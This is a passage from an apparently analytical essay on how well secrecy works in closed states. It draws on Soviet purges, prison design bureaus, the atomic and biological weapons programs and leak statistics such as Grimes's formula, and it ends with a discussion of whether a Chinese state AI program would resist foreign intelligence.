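Shifman counts 11 victims among the employees and names five whom the state condemned to death. In *Highlighting Ukrainian Contributions to the Development of the Field of Particle Physics*, Hryn'ova, Strikha and Grekov (2026) report 16 arrests and eight executions.

Many of the people killed in the purge never had access to secrets, so protecting secrets cannot explain all of it. But the charges at Kharkov were largely about foreigners. Ivan Obreimov was arrested partly because he had invited foreign scientists, according to the Iofe Center's *Obreimov Ivan Vasilievich*. Leipunsky, who had succeeded him as director, signed a confession that he had brought in a "spy", the German physicist Friedrich Houtermans, and had overrated the importance of ties with Western science. None of these accounts identifies a real spy among the victims.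 In 1940 the NKVD itself handed Houtermans and Weissberg, who both knew the institute's work well, to Nazi Germany.

Landau had already fled to Moscow when the police arrested him in April 1938, and he survived because the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa appealed to Stalin. His group scattered. One member, Isaak Pomeranchuk, took a teaching job at an institute for the tanning industry, as *The Life and Legacy of Pomeranchuk* describes. Other fields suffered too. The Iofe Center's *Pulkovo case (1936-1937)* reports that the police arrested more than 100 scientists and specialists in Leningrad alone, and that many of the people implicated across the country were helping to search for oil and minerals.

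How much research Ukraine lost is harder to say. Hryn'ova and colleagues report that about a quarter of nuclear physics papers in the 1930s (presumably of Soviet ones) came from Ukraine. Only three of the 102 Soviet and Russian groups in experiments at Fermilab, an American accelerator laboratory, between 1972 and 2017 were based in Ukraine. But papers and research groups are different measures, and the Soviet government also concentrated particle physics at Dubna, near Moscow, from 1956.

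Shifman's claim that Kharkov ceased to exist as a center of excellence is fair for the years just after the purge and for Landau's theory group, which never recovered, but it is too sweeping for the institute as a whole. In 1940 Fritz Lange, a German whom the police had left alone, and two colleagues proposed a uranium bomb to the government, which did not take up the idea. By 1965 the institute had the largest linear electron accelerator in Europe.

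### Designers in prison

The police arrested Andrei Tupolev, the country's best-known aircraft designer, in October 1937 and Sergei Korolev, a 31-year-old rocket engineer, in June 1938. Korolev spent months at a gold mine in Kolyma, in the far north-east. In 1940 the authorities moved him to Moscow to work under Tupolev, who was by then designing a bomber as a prisoner in a design bureau. These prison bureaus, known as sharashki, offered scientists and engineers better conditions than the camps in exchange for technical work.

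Tupolev led 150 specialists, who worked under constant threat but did not starve, according to HistoryNet's review of a memoir by Leonid Kerber, one of the prisoners. They designed the Tu-2, a bomber that served in World War II. HistoryNet also credits them with the Pe-2, but another prisoner, Vladimir Petlyakov, led that work.

These aircraft show that engineers could do good work in prison, but Tupolev had also designed good aircraft before his arrest. The prison bureaus recovered some of the talent lost to the arrests. Korolev remained a prisoner until 1944, and the police had shot the two men who ran his rocket institute. After the war, Soviet engineers began their long-range rocket program by copying the German V-2. Nobody knows how far they would have got by then without the arrests.

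Lateral Magazine's *Science in the Sharashki* explains the prison bureaus as a way to use experts whom the Bolsheviks needed but did not trust because they had trained before the revolution. That may be true of older engineers, but it does not fit Korolev, who was ten in 1917 and trained under Soviet rule. The bureaus also suited a state obsessed with security, since their staff could not travel, meet foreigners or change jobs.

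### Harrison's secrecy tax

Harrison's *Secret Leviathan* is the most systematic account of how secrecy harmed the Soviet state in ordinary times. It argues that secrecy at first adds to state capacity, roughly a government's ability to make decisions and have its officials carry them out, because rulers can act without pressure from lobbies, voters or journalists. Past a certain point, each further restriction makes the regime safer but reduces its capacity. Harrison thinks Soviet leaders knowingly went past that point because they cared more about staying in power.

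He calls the burden of these procedures a secrecy tax. The registers, receipts and inventories used to track secret documents were also secret, so clerks had to register them too.

In *Secrecy and State Capacity*, Harrison (2017) estimates the burden of secrecy from 1,003 management files of the Lithuanian KGB, dating from 1954 to 1982. Thirty-four percent of the files were used only to keep track of secret paperwork. Police work, the next largest category, made up 20 percent. He puts the burden at about ten times that of American government secrecy in 2010, using measures as similar as he could make them.

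Harrison himself urges caution about these figures. The files in the archive may not represent all the paper the KGB produced, and a third of the files need not have taken up a third of the working day. A secret police force probably also spent more effort on secrecy than a ministry of light industry did. The American figure comes from a different kind of government in the computer age. The Soviet burden was probably much heavier than the American one, but the factor of ten is only a rough estimate.

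Fear added to the damage secrecy did after June 1947, when Stalin introduced a law that severely punished officials for sharing secret information, even through carelessness. The location of every labor camp was secret, but a camp commandant could not order food, receive a rail shipment or pay a bill without telling somebody where his camp was. Commandants wrote to their superiors so that they would share responsibility for the problem. The superiors set up committees, which debated several solutions for years and adopted none. In 1948 the Interior Ministry refused to tell the Finance Ministry how many prisoners it was paying for. Even the new rules for handling secret and top-secret papers were top secret, so officials cleared only for secret papers could not read the rules they had to obey.

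The camps kept running because officials found ways around the law and gradually stopped worrying. Harrison estimates that the scare wasted many thousands of hours of officials' time, but he could not count them.

### Choosing staff by their files

Secrecy also affected who got the important jobs, since most responsible posts required a clearance. In both 1973 and 1981, the Lithuanian KGB rejected about 7 percent of the candidates managers proposed. That figure understates the effect of vetting, because managers would not have proposed people who were sure to fail.

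In December 1972 the KGB in the Lithuanian town of Panevėžys reported on 79 people who held senior posts despite compromising material in their files. Only three of the 128 items against them concerned something the person had recently done, such as attending church or meeting foreigners without permission. Most of the others concerned family background, relatives, or wartime and postwar events more than 20 years earlier. Harrison concludes that the KGB could not observe loyalty and relied on poor substitutes, which held back loyal people with bad family histories and let through disloyal people with good ones. Gordievsky, who came from a KGB family, is an obvious example of the second error.

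The same report lists ten people whom the KGB had actually refused clearance. Recent behavior accounted for five of the 28 items in their files, a larger share than in the longer list, so the KGB's refusals may have been somewhat less arbitrary than that list suggests.

Vetting may also have kept out the most able people, though this is harder to establish. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin predict this effect, because a dictator has most to fear from subordinates who are both competent and disloyal, and so tests competent people more strictly. The ten people refused clearance averaged 14.2 years of education, against 12.5 for the 79 in senior posts. This fits the prediction, but the sample is very small, and those refused were also about five years younger, which might explain their longer schooling. Harrison says only that this kind of adverse selection is possible. He also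 notes that the state often kept suspect people in their jobs because it had nobody to replace them.

### Information that did not reach the people who needed it

Compartmentation can keep information from colleagues who could use it, as well as from spies. In the 1930s, Soviet weapons designers cited secrecy to keep potential buyers and competitors away from their projects. Secrecy also protected defense plant managers from their own government. Their plants refused to tell the Defense Ministry what their products cost to make, although the law tied prices to costs and the ministry needed the figures to check what it was paying.

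By the 1980s, according to Harrison, not even the Soviet Union's leaders knew how much it spent on defense. The official figure for 1980 was 17.1 billion rubles, while the CIA estimated 94 billion and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute about half that. The party's leaders decided in November 1986 to publish the true figure, but officials found that subsidies and artificial prices had hidden much of the cost from them as well, so even a spy in the Kremlin could not have stolen it. Mikhail Gorbachev finally announced a total of 77.3 billion rubles for 1989, which Western experts still thought too low.

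The atomic project restricted its most valuable information in the same way. Soviet intelligence had obtained the Maud Report, in which British scientists concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible. According to The New York Review of Books' review of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*, when the government considered restarting nuclear research in 1942, it asked several scientists whether a bomb was possible but did not tell them about the intelligence.

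Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, saw the stolen material, and Physics Today's *History of the Soviet atomic industry* says it gave him a clear grasp of American progress. Few others were allowed to read it, so the rest depended on him to steer them toward the right problems. But the restriction protected sources such as Fuchs and Hall, and physicists who had not seen the stolen results could check them independently. This mattered because Lavrenti Beria, the police chief who oversaw the project, remained suspicious.

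The nuclear physicists at Kharkov became a secret unit called Laboratory No. 1 in 1946. Typists there had to leave blanks in reports that only the head of the project could fill in. New employees signed a statement that even the laboratory's structure and staff were state secrets. Tan'shyna does not say how much time such rules took up.

### Copying the IBM System/360

In January 1970 the Soviet Union had about 5,500 working computers, while the United States had 62,500 and Western Europe 24,000, according to *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017), an online history of Soviet computing. The best Soviet machine, the BESM-6, was a capable design, but factories built only about 350 in 20 years.

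The Soviet government decided in 1967 to catch up by following a Western model. Cappiello's University of Maryland thesis describes this as a choice between continuing to make computers and taking them from abroad. The model was IBM's System/360, a family of computers that could all run the same programs. The Soviet Union and its East European allies built the resulting machines, known as the Unified System or Ryad. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* describes them as patterned on the System/360 and later on the IBM 370, whose documents the KGB had orders to steal.

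The decision is still controversial. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)* defends it, arguing that earlier Soviet machines differed greatly from Western practice, while the new ones used common standards for tapes, disks and punched cards. The American design also had support outside the bureaucracy. In 1966 the institute of Sergei Lebedev, the country's leading computer designer, had praised features of the IBM series in a report on the project, according to the museum.

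Critics reply that copying kept the best Soviet engineers trying to catch up with IBM machines that kept improving, using inferior components. *RYAD*, an online forum post, calls the decision to copy a tremendous blow to Soviet designers. It says the bloc installed more than 15,000 of the machines, but they were unreliable, rarely fully compatible with IBM's, and years late with new features. *Pioneers of Soviet Computing*, Malinovsky's history of the field, also describes the political and personal struggles over the project.

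Copying cannot have created the computing gap, which was already wide in 1967. It probably gave the bloc more usable computers than it would otherwise have had, but made the bloc unlikely ever to take the lead. Similarly, stolen technology slowed East Germany's decline in computing relative to West Germany but did not reverse it.

Secrecy explains only part of the Soviet lag. Harrison notes that the state monopolized early digital technology and kept it away from anyone it considered unreliable, which must have limited how many people could experiment with it. But the small number of BESM-6 computers built looks more like a failure of industry than a result of secrecy.

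### Why the atomic and space programs succeeded

The Soviet atomic and space programs worked under some of the country's strictest secrecy. Yet the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, and in 1957 Korolev's team put the first satellite into orbit. Anyone who claims that secrecy makes a program fail has to explain these results.

The atomic project had first claim on resources. Physics Today (1996) reports that Stalin made it the top national priority on 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, with Beria in charge. A decree of March 1946 allotted the project's Kharkov laboratory 150 staff, $100,000 worth of equipment from the United States and Britain, and foreign currency for scientific literature. It also required the military to release 22 specialists whom the laboratory had requested by name. Ordinary secret institutes were also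 better supplied than open ones, but few could expect Stalin to sign an order for their supplies.

The project also used forced labor. *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag* reports that by August 1945 a uranium combine in Central Asia had 2,295 prisoners working, chosen partly for their skills in mining, geology and chemistry. Prisoners also helped build the atomic towns, according to The Moscow Times' *The slaves who built the Soviet atomic bomb*. The state could therefore build quickly in remote places without competing for workers, but no budget recorded the harm to the prisoners.

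Physicists also had some protection from persecution. Landau joked that the survival of Soviet physics was the first successful case of nuclear deterrence. The Independent's obituary of Yuli Khariton, a leading bomb designer, says he could telephone Beria and tell him not to exile someone he needed. In 1948 the authorities condemned genetics as a false science, and physicists had reason to fear the same for quantum mechanics and relativity. Kurchatov's deputy, Igor Golovin, later said that Beria had raised the idea of condemning the two theories and that Kurchatov replied that the bomb depended on both. The story is second-hand, but the authorities did cancel a conference planned for 1949 at which ideologists were expected to attack modern physics.

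Beria's two roles help explain this protection. He could arrest the physicists, but he also had to answer to Stalin for their results, so arresting a good one would have hurt him. The scientists at Kharkov in 1937 had no protector with the same power and the same interest in keeping them at work.

The nature of the task also helped. Soviet designers lost less from being cut off from foreign colleagues because the Americans had shown that a bomb would work and the Soviets had much of the design. Managers could use secrecy to hide the cost of a tank or the output of a factory, but not the failure of a bomb or a rocket to work as planned.

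Priority did not guarantee success when there was no finished design to follow. The Soviet Moon rocket, the N1, was also a secret state project, and it failed in all four of its launches between 1969 and 1972. Giving the bomb priority also took specialists, equipment and foreign currency away from other institutes, which had to follow many of the same secrecy rules without the help that made those rules bearable.

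## The Soviet biological weapons program and the problem of unseen secrets

The Soviet biological weapons program was as secret as the atomic project, and the Soviet Union hid it for much longer. It expanded from the early 1970s in breach of a treaty, employed about 65,000 people at its height, and ran for about 18 years before a senior insider described it to the West. It is the strongest Soviet case for the claim that authoritarian states keep secrets well. But we cannot infer from one well-kept secret how often such states succeed, and nobody can count the secrets that never came out.

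### A treaty and a hidden expansion

In November 1969 the United States announced it was giving up biological weapons, and Britain then proposed a treaty to ban them. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014), a statement submitted to the US Congress, notes that Soviet and American negotiators dropped the British draft's provisions for on-site inspection. The Soviet program dated from 1928, and at the end of 1971 the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of it. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention a few months later, in April 1972.

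Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization the Politburo set up in 1973 and 1974. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, describes 52 sites and says real civilian work never made up much more than 15 percent of the activity at any of them. Davis, who had worked on the subject for British defence intelligence, estimates that Biopreparat employed at least 50,000 people and the Defense Ministry's own facilities another 15,000. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the history that Leitenberg wrote with Raymond Zilinskas, also gives a total of 65,000. Not all of them can have known what the work was for, since some of the sites were workshops and garages.

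Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, was the program's main scientific promoter. Soviet biology was far behind the West's, and he reportedly said that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. Biopreparat's scientists used genetic engineering to make microbes deadlier or resistant to antibiotics. By 1990 the program had tested 13 agents for use as weapons and had reserve factories that could start producing thousands of tons within a year of an order.

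Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the program was more highly classified than nuclear weapons because the Biological Weapons Convention made it illegal. Access required a special "F clearance", which very few people held at first. Even Biopreparat's managers were not told how the leadership made decisions or planned to use the weapons, though they picked up some of this from military scientists who talked at work or while relaxing. The KGB also told the staff that the United States was secretly doing the same work. Some thought this was a crude appeal to patriotism, but it gave the others a reason to see their work as defence.

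The United States had guarded its own program much less carefully. Theodor Rosebury, a leading scientist in the wartime American program, published two books that helped the Soviet program. In 1962 and 1972 the Pentagon released technical details of its biological bomblets, which Soviet designers apparently copied.

### The anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military facility in Sverdlovsk, in the Urals, because maintenance workers had not replaced a filter. At least 68 people died. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces how the news reached the West. In October 1979, a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt reported that a germ accident had killed thousands. The CIA at first thought the evidence insufficient. Analysts later rechecked satellite photographs and intercepted signals from the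 spring and found signs of roadblocks, decontamination trucks and a visit by the defense minister. The United States had held some of the evidence for months before anyone knew to look for it.

By March 1980 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence arm, thought the evidence pointed strongly to an illegal store of biological agents. The Soviet government replied that people had eaten tainted meat. The lie was hard to disprove because anthrax was common in the region's livestock and the city was closed to foreigners.

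American intelligence analysts never believed the Soviet account of the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, but some Western scientists did. The CIA had asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and longtime campaigner against biological weapons, to review its evidence. He noticed that it came mostly from second-hand reports by Soviet doctors and included no cases of intestinal anthrax, although the CIA believed that some victims had eaten infected meat after the accident. An American professor who had lived in Sverdlovsk that April told Meselson he had seen nothing unusual. The US government had also accused Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and Meselson had helped to show that this charge was unfounded.

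In April 1988 Meselson arranged for Soviet scientists to present their account and autopsy data in the United States. He called the tainted-meat explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what was known about anthrax, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. He was wrong about the cause, but his doubts about part of the American account were justified. People had kept dying for nearly two months, and American analysts had attributed the later deaths to infected meat. Scientists later rediscovered studies from the 1950s indicating that inhaled anthrax can take weeks to cause symptoms, so the spores alone could explain those deaths.

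Boris Yeltsin, the party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, later became Russia's leader and admitted the truth to President Bush in February 1992. Meselson then took a team to the city, where autopsy slides showed damage typical of inhaled anthrax. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow zone that ran south from the military facility to the edge of the city. Livestock had died farther along the same line, and the wind had blown from the north shortly before the outbreak.

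The study settled where the anthrax came from but not how much escaped. Meselson put the amount at no more than a gram, which could have come from the defensive research that the treaty allowed. American weapons specialists thought it must have been pounds. A defector later testified that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale, which fits better with the larger estimate.

Soviet officials could not keep the outbreak secret for a year because too many people in the city had seen the sick and the soldiers. But they hid its cause for 13 years by controlling the medical records and access to the site.

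### Pasechnik, Alibek and what the West had missed

Western governments mostly stopped looking for biological weapons after 1969. Davis recalls that they closed intelligence desks and cut budgets, and that in 1979 a senior British official called the threat "nebulous". Sverdlovsk revived American interest, and in 1986 the DIA said publicly that the Soviet effort was too large to be peaceful and was quickly adopting new biotechnology. The West suspected an illegal program and knew roughly the direction of its research, but had no reliable account of the program's size, Biopreparat's role or what the genetic engineers had achieved. The American accusations turned out to understate the program.

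Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and supplied much of the missing information. Leitenberg dates the defection to late October and Zilinskas to March. October seems more likely because it fits better with the timing of the formal protest that Britain and the United States made to Moscow in March 1990.

Western leaders and officials then raised the program with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev denied that it existed, although Politburo papers prove that he knew about it. Soviet officers were also lying to him and the rest of the Politburo. In January 1991, British and American specialists secretly visited Biopreparat sites for the first time.

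Kanatjan Alibekov (now known as Ken Alibek), a deputy director of Biopreparat, defected to the United States in 1992. He had developed a strain of anthrax for a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which Moscow had set up to replace the production lost at Sverdlovsk. The plant could make an estimated 300 tons of spores in 220 days. American officials learned its full extent only when newly independent Kazakhstan let them visit in 1995.

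Defectors from the civilian side could reveal only part of the program. Davis writes that intercontinental missiles with plague warheads were available before 1985, but Leitenberg says there is no evidence for such warheads. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, because the Russian Defense Ministry has kept its records secret and its three main biological laboratories were still closed to foreign inspectors in 2014.

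The program stayed hidden for the 18 years before Pasechnik's defection partly because Western governments did not look hard for it, so we can't tell how long Soviet secrecy would have held if they had. Some insiders may have talked before Pasechnik did, without much effect. An unsigned American memorandum of September 1992 summarizes what its author had learned over several years from former Soviet citizens who had worked in the program.

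Soviet intelligence had the opposite difficulty of confirming that a program did not exist. After 1969 the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States still had a secret biological weapons program. American officials stopped this foolish deception in 1971, before the treaty was signed. Leitenberg concludes from interviews with Soviet officials that the deception did not affect their decision to violate the treaty. Soviet spies never found an American program because there wasn't one, but Moscow could not easily have told whether the program was absent or perfectly hidden.

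### Why known leaks are a poor measure

The number of leaks the public can expect to know about is the product of three quantities:

K = S × q × v

S is the number of secrets a state has, q is the chance that any one of them leaks, and v is the chance that a leak becomes public. People who compare how well states keep secrets want to know q, but they can observe only K. The invented figures below show how badly K can mislead them about q.

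| | Secrets (S) | Chance of a leak (q) | Chance it becomes public (v) | Known leaks (K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 1,000 | 4% | 50% | 20 |
| Leaky closed state | 1,000 | 20% | 10% | 20 |
| Tight closed state | 4,000 | 1% | 50% | 20 |

All three states have 20 known leaks, but the first closed state leaks five times as often as the democracy and the second only a quarter as often. An observer who had only the list of known cases could not tell the three states apart.

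Survivorship bias can therefore make a closed state look either worse or better at keeping secrets than it is. The list of known cases leaves out any secrets the Defense Ministry's biologists never revealed. It also leaves out any agent who was never caught and whose foreign employer never named him. Mitrokhin's name is public largely because he insisted that his notes be published.

The chance that a leak becomes public also varies between countries. The United States usually prosecutes spies in open court, including some who failed to pass anything on, while China announces only the cases it chooses to. Open trials therefore raise the number of known cases in democracies, even if their secrets are no less safe. Some cases still stay hidden for a long time, as that of the atomic spy Oscar Seborer did.

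The Soviet collapse also revealed many old leaks, so comparing known Soviet leaks with those from a closed state that still exists will tend to make the existing state look better at keeping secrets.

A better method would be to list a state's secrets, whether or not they leaked, and then find out which ones its adversaries had learned. That would require the internal files of both sides. The Soviet bomb and biological programs come closer to such a test than the spy cases do, because historians can compare what Moscow was doing with what Western analysts wrote at the time. But these are only two programs, and historians did not choose them at random.

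### Grimes's formula

The physicist David Grimes tried to calculate how long a large group can keep a secret. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to test claims such as the one that NASA faked the moon landings. If N people share a secret, he gives the chance that one of them exposes it within t years as

L = 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N])

Here p is the chance that any one person exposes the secret in a given year. The expression (1 − p)^N is the chance that everyone stays silent that year, so the part in square brackets is the chance that at least one person exposes it. Grimes treats this as a constant yearly rate of exposure. His lowest estimate of p, which he used to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt, is 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, or about four in a million.

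Suppose that 30,000 people in the Soviet biological program, a little under half the staff, understood what it was for. About 15 years passed between the founding of Biopreparat and Pasechnik's defection. The chance that all 30,000 stay silent for a year is about 0.885, which makes the yearly rate of exposure 0.115. Over 15 years,

L = 1 − exp(−15 × 0.115) ≈ 0.82

By this estimate, the secret had an 82 percent chance of coming out within that time. Grimes calculates that a group can have no more than 838 members if it wants to keep the risk of exposure to 5 percent over 15 years.

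The calculation looks more informative than it is. Grimes estimated p from three American secrets that insiders had exposed: an internet surveillance program run by the NSA, the Tuskegee study that left men with syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each had reached at least a 50 percent chance of exposure by the time it came out. His lowest p comes from the NSA case, where he counted the agency's whole staff of 30,000 and a period of six years. With 30,000 people, therefore, his formula must give a 50 percent chance after six years, and 15 years is two and a half times as long:

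L = 1 − (1/2)^(15/6) ≈ 0.82

The result for Biopreparat is only the assumption about the NSA, extended to 15 years.

All three of Grimes's secrets had also come out, which is a clear case of survivorship bias. If there were ten programs like the NSA's and the other nine stayed secret for the same six years, that would be one exposure in about 60 program-years, or a rate of 1/60 a year. The chance of exposure over 15 years would then fall from 82 percent to about 22 percent. Nobody knows which figure is closer, because the number of such programs is unknown.

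Grimes admits that using exposed cases may make p too high. He replies that his other assumptions push it down, such as counting all of the NSA's staff when most knew nothing about the program. This is reasonable, but he cannot show that the two errors cancel out. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) rejects the argument altogether and thinks that some types of conspiracy do not tend to fail.

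The formula has a more basic flaw for comparing political systems, because all its data come from one democracy. Edward Snowden, who exposed the NSA program, could fly abroad with his files, whereas a Soviet scientist needed permission to leave the country and risked execution for treason. Applying an American value of p to the Soviet Union assumes that these controls had no effect on leaks, which is the question in dispute.

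The formula also assumes that one leak is enough to expose a secret. Émigrés reported the Sverdlovsk accident within months, but the argument about its cause lasted more than a decade. Grimes later noted in a *Correction* (2016) that his original equation holds only if the number of people stays constant. Biopreparat grew, so a proper calculation would add up a changing yearly rate, though this matters much less than the uncertainty about p.

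Biopreparat does not refute Grimes either. By his figures, it had an 18 percent chance of staying secret for 15 years, which is not especially low. Choosing an example because it stayed secret for a long time is also the same mistake as estimating p from secrets that leaked.

### How long the secrets lasted

Disclosure lags are easier to establish than leak rates. Most of the dates in the table below are approximate, and the last row gives the lag before the public found out.

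| Secret | Began | First reliable outside knowledge | Main source | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large Soviet atomic program | 1945 | 1946 | German specialists | 1 year |
| First Soviet atomic test | August 1949 | September 1949 | Air samples | Under a month |
| Small size of the Soviet missile force | 1957 | 1961 | Satellites, with support from Penkovsky | 4 years |
| Soviet missiles in Cuba | Mid-1962 | October 1962 | U-2 photographs | A few months |
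| Technical details of the MiG-25 | 1967, first display | 1976 | Belenko | 9 years |
| Stasi science sector | 1970 | 1979 | Stiller | 9 years |
| KGB Directorate T | 1970 | 1981 | Vetrov | 11 years |
| Operation RYaN | 1981 | 1983 | Gordievsky | 2 years |
| Cause of the Sverdlovsk deaths | 1979 | 1992 | Yeltsin, then Meselson's team | 13 years |
| Expanded Soviet biological program | 1971 | 1989 | Pasechnik | 18 years |
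| Ultra, from Moscow | 1940 | About 1942 | John Cairncross | 2 years |
| Ultra, from the public | 1940 | 1974 | A former officer's book | 34 years |

Ultra was the British name for intelligence from German and other enemy messages, deciphered mostly at Bletchley Park, north of London. By the end of the war, about 10,000 people worked there and at its outstations. Germany did not discover during the war that Britain was reading its main ciphers, and the British public learned of it only in 1974, when F. W. Winterbotham published *The Ultra Secret*. A democracy can evidently keep thousands of people quiet for decades, at least about work they are proud of.

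But Moscow knew about Ultra. Cairncross, a British civil servant who spied for the Soviet Union, worked at Bletchley Park in 1942 and 1943 and smuggled out deciphered German messages. Britain was already giving the Soviets some of the same intelligence while disguising its source, so Cairncross mainly revealed the source. Anyone judging British security from the public record in 1973 would have found no sign of Ultra, let alone of a leak.

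The short lags mostly concern things that cameras or air filters could detect, such as a nuclear explosion or a missile site. RYaN is an exception, since MI6 happened to have an agent in an office that received the orders. The longest lags concern work done inside ordinary-looking buildings. Satellite photographs could show a Biopreparat plant, but not whether its tanks held vaccine or anthrax, so the West had to wait for someone who had worked there to defect.

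Averaging these lags would underestimate how long Soviet secrets lasted, because the table can include only secrets that have come out. It has no entry for the Defense Ministry's three biological laboratories, whose secrets had still not come out by 2014, 43 years after the program's expansion.

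## Would a Chinese state AI program be harder to penetrate?

An AI program, like the Soviet biological one, can operate in buildings that look ordinary from outside, so foreign intelligence services would probably need a source inside to learn what it was doing. Recruiting one in a Chinese lab is probably harder than in an American company, and in 2026 China made it harder still by restricting AI researchers' travel. But much of the difference comes from weak security at American companies, and nobody has publicly shown that China has a secret central program.

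### Who makes the claim

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist who has written books on government secrecy and whistleblowers, writes in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that infiltrating Chinese AI labs is "probably much more difficult" than infiltrating those of the United States and its allies. He argues that leading Chinese firms have close ties to the government and must assist it at any time, and that the government faces few limits on spying on its own people. These are reasonable grounds, but he cites no case in which a foreign service tried to get into a Chinese lab and failed.

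Arnold was criticizing a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had argued earlier in 2025 that states would sabotage a rival's project before it could produce superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every field. Fear of sabotage would deter each side from trying. This works only if each side can tell how far the other has got. A false alarm could lead to an attack on a harmless commercial data center, while a missed breakthrough could leave the rival with a decisive lead. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the proposal against its critics.

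Other writers have focused on how vulnerable the American side is. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, complained in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that American labs "treat security as an afterthought". He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks. Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security of any lab, rated itself at the lowest of five levels.

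In *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report for the firm Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris (2025) call all the leading American labs "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, but many are anonymous and parts of the report are redacted, so outsiders cannot check much of it. The public cases they cite include a Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets and Chinese hackers who obtained a Microsoft encryption key. These cases prove that American companies are vulnerable, but not that China has a source in every lab. Harris and Harris also concede that most of the labs had improved their security somewhat since 2024. Lohn (2026) still described American AI companies as "relative upstarts" with little experience of sophisticated espionage in April 2026 testimony to a commission that advises Congress on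 China.

These warnings compare American companies with the Chinese state, so they mix up whether governments guard secrets better than start-ups with whether dictatorships guard them better than democracies. Aschenbrenner reports a security expert's estimate that China could probably steal a private lab's most advanced model if it made this its top priority, and that only something like a government project could reduce the chance to below 10 percent. If the expert is right, an American state program would also be much harder to penetrate than an American company.

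Researchers who study how to verify AI treaties are more hopeful that insiders would expose a secret program. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, argues that even a carefully compartmented state project would involve many people, some of whom might talk. This is consistent with Arnold's view, since a Chinese program could be harder to penetrate than an American one and still leak.

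### What exists in China now

China's leading AI developers are mostly private firms, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI. Many publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough computing power can run and study the models. Arnold counts this openness as an advantage for American intelligence.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, two researchers on AI policy, dispute that China is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks. In The Wire China in about mid-2025, they reported no signs of major investment in an AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. They said that most of the government's influential advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and that its leaders cared more about spreading AI through the economy.

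Harris and Harris read the evidence differently. They suggest that China's announced infrastructure spending, about a quarter of a trillion dollars adjusted for local prices, may be a first step toward a national superintelligence strategy. The spending fits either interpretation, because the same data centers could serve ordinary businesses or a central project. The absence of visible signs of a central project is also weak evidence that none exists, as Western governments learned from the Soviet biological program. That observation is also more than a year old.

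The Chinese state does fund AGI research openly. In *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Hannas, Chang and Chou describe state-backed institutes and computing centers in the inland city of Wuhan. They found the street where two of the centers stand, photographs of the buildings, and the AI center's computing capacity. One institute had announced plans for a team of 200 researchers. The government has also publicized a national network of computing sites. In *More than Meets the AI* (2025), Hanso describes the government's plan for eight hubs and ten large clusters of data centers.

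A secret program could run inside these known facilities. One of the two Wuhan centers already does computing for national defense as well as aerospace and genetics, and a visitor could not tell from the building what its machines were computing.

### Controls on AI staff

Most of what is known about the travel restrictions comes from anonymous sources who spoke to Bloomberg. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* carried Bloomberg's first report in May 2026, and The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) carried the second in September. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) summarizes the exit-ban rules, which are public.

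| Date | Measure | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Advice to avoid visiting the United States | Top AI founders and researchers |
| May 2026 (reported) | Official approval before any trip abroad | Selected founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek |
| September 2026 (reported) | Official approval, even for short trips | Spouses and children of some AI and chip executives |
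| 15 September 2026 (in force) | Possible exit bans | Citizens who endanger "industrial or technological security" or break the rules on importing and exporting technology |

The approval rule is not a ban, and it is unclear how many people it affects. The authorities choose who is covered by their importance to the country, not only by rank or employer. Under the exit-ban rules, people who engage in illegal activities abroad can also lose the right to leave China for six months to three years after they return. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, warned that officials could define such activities vaguely and that outsiders would learn how the rules worked only from cases.

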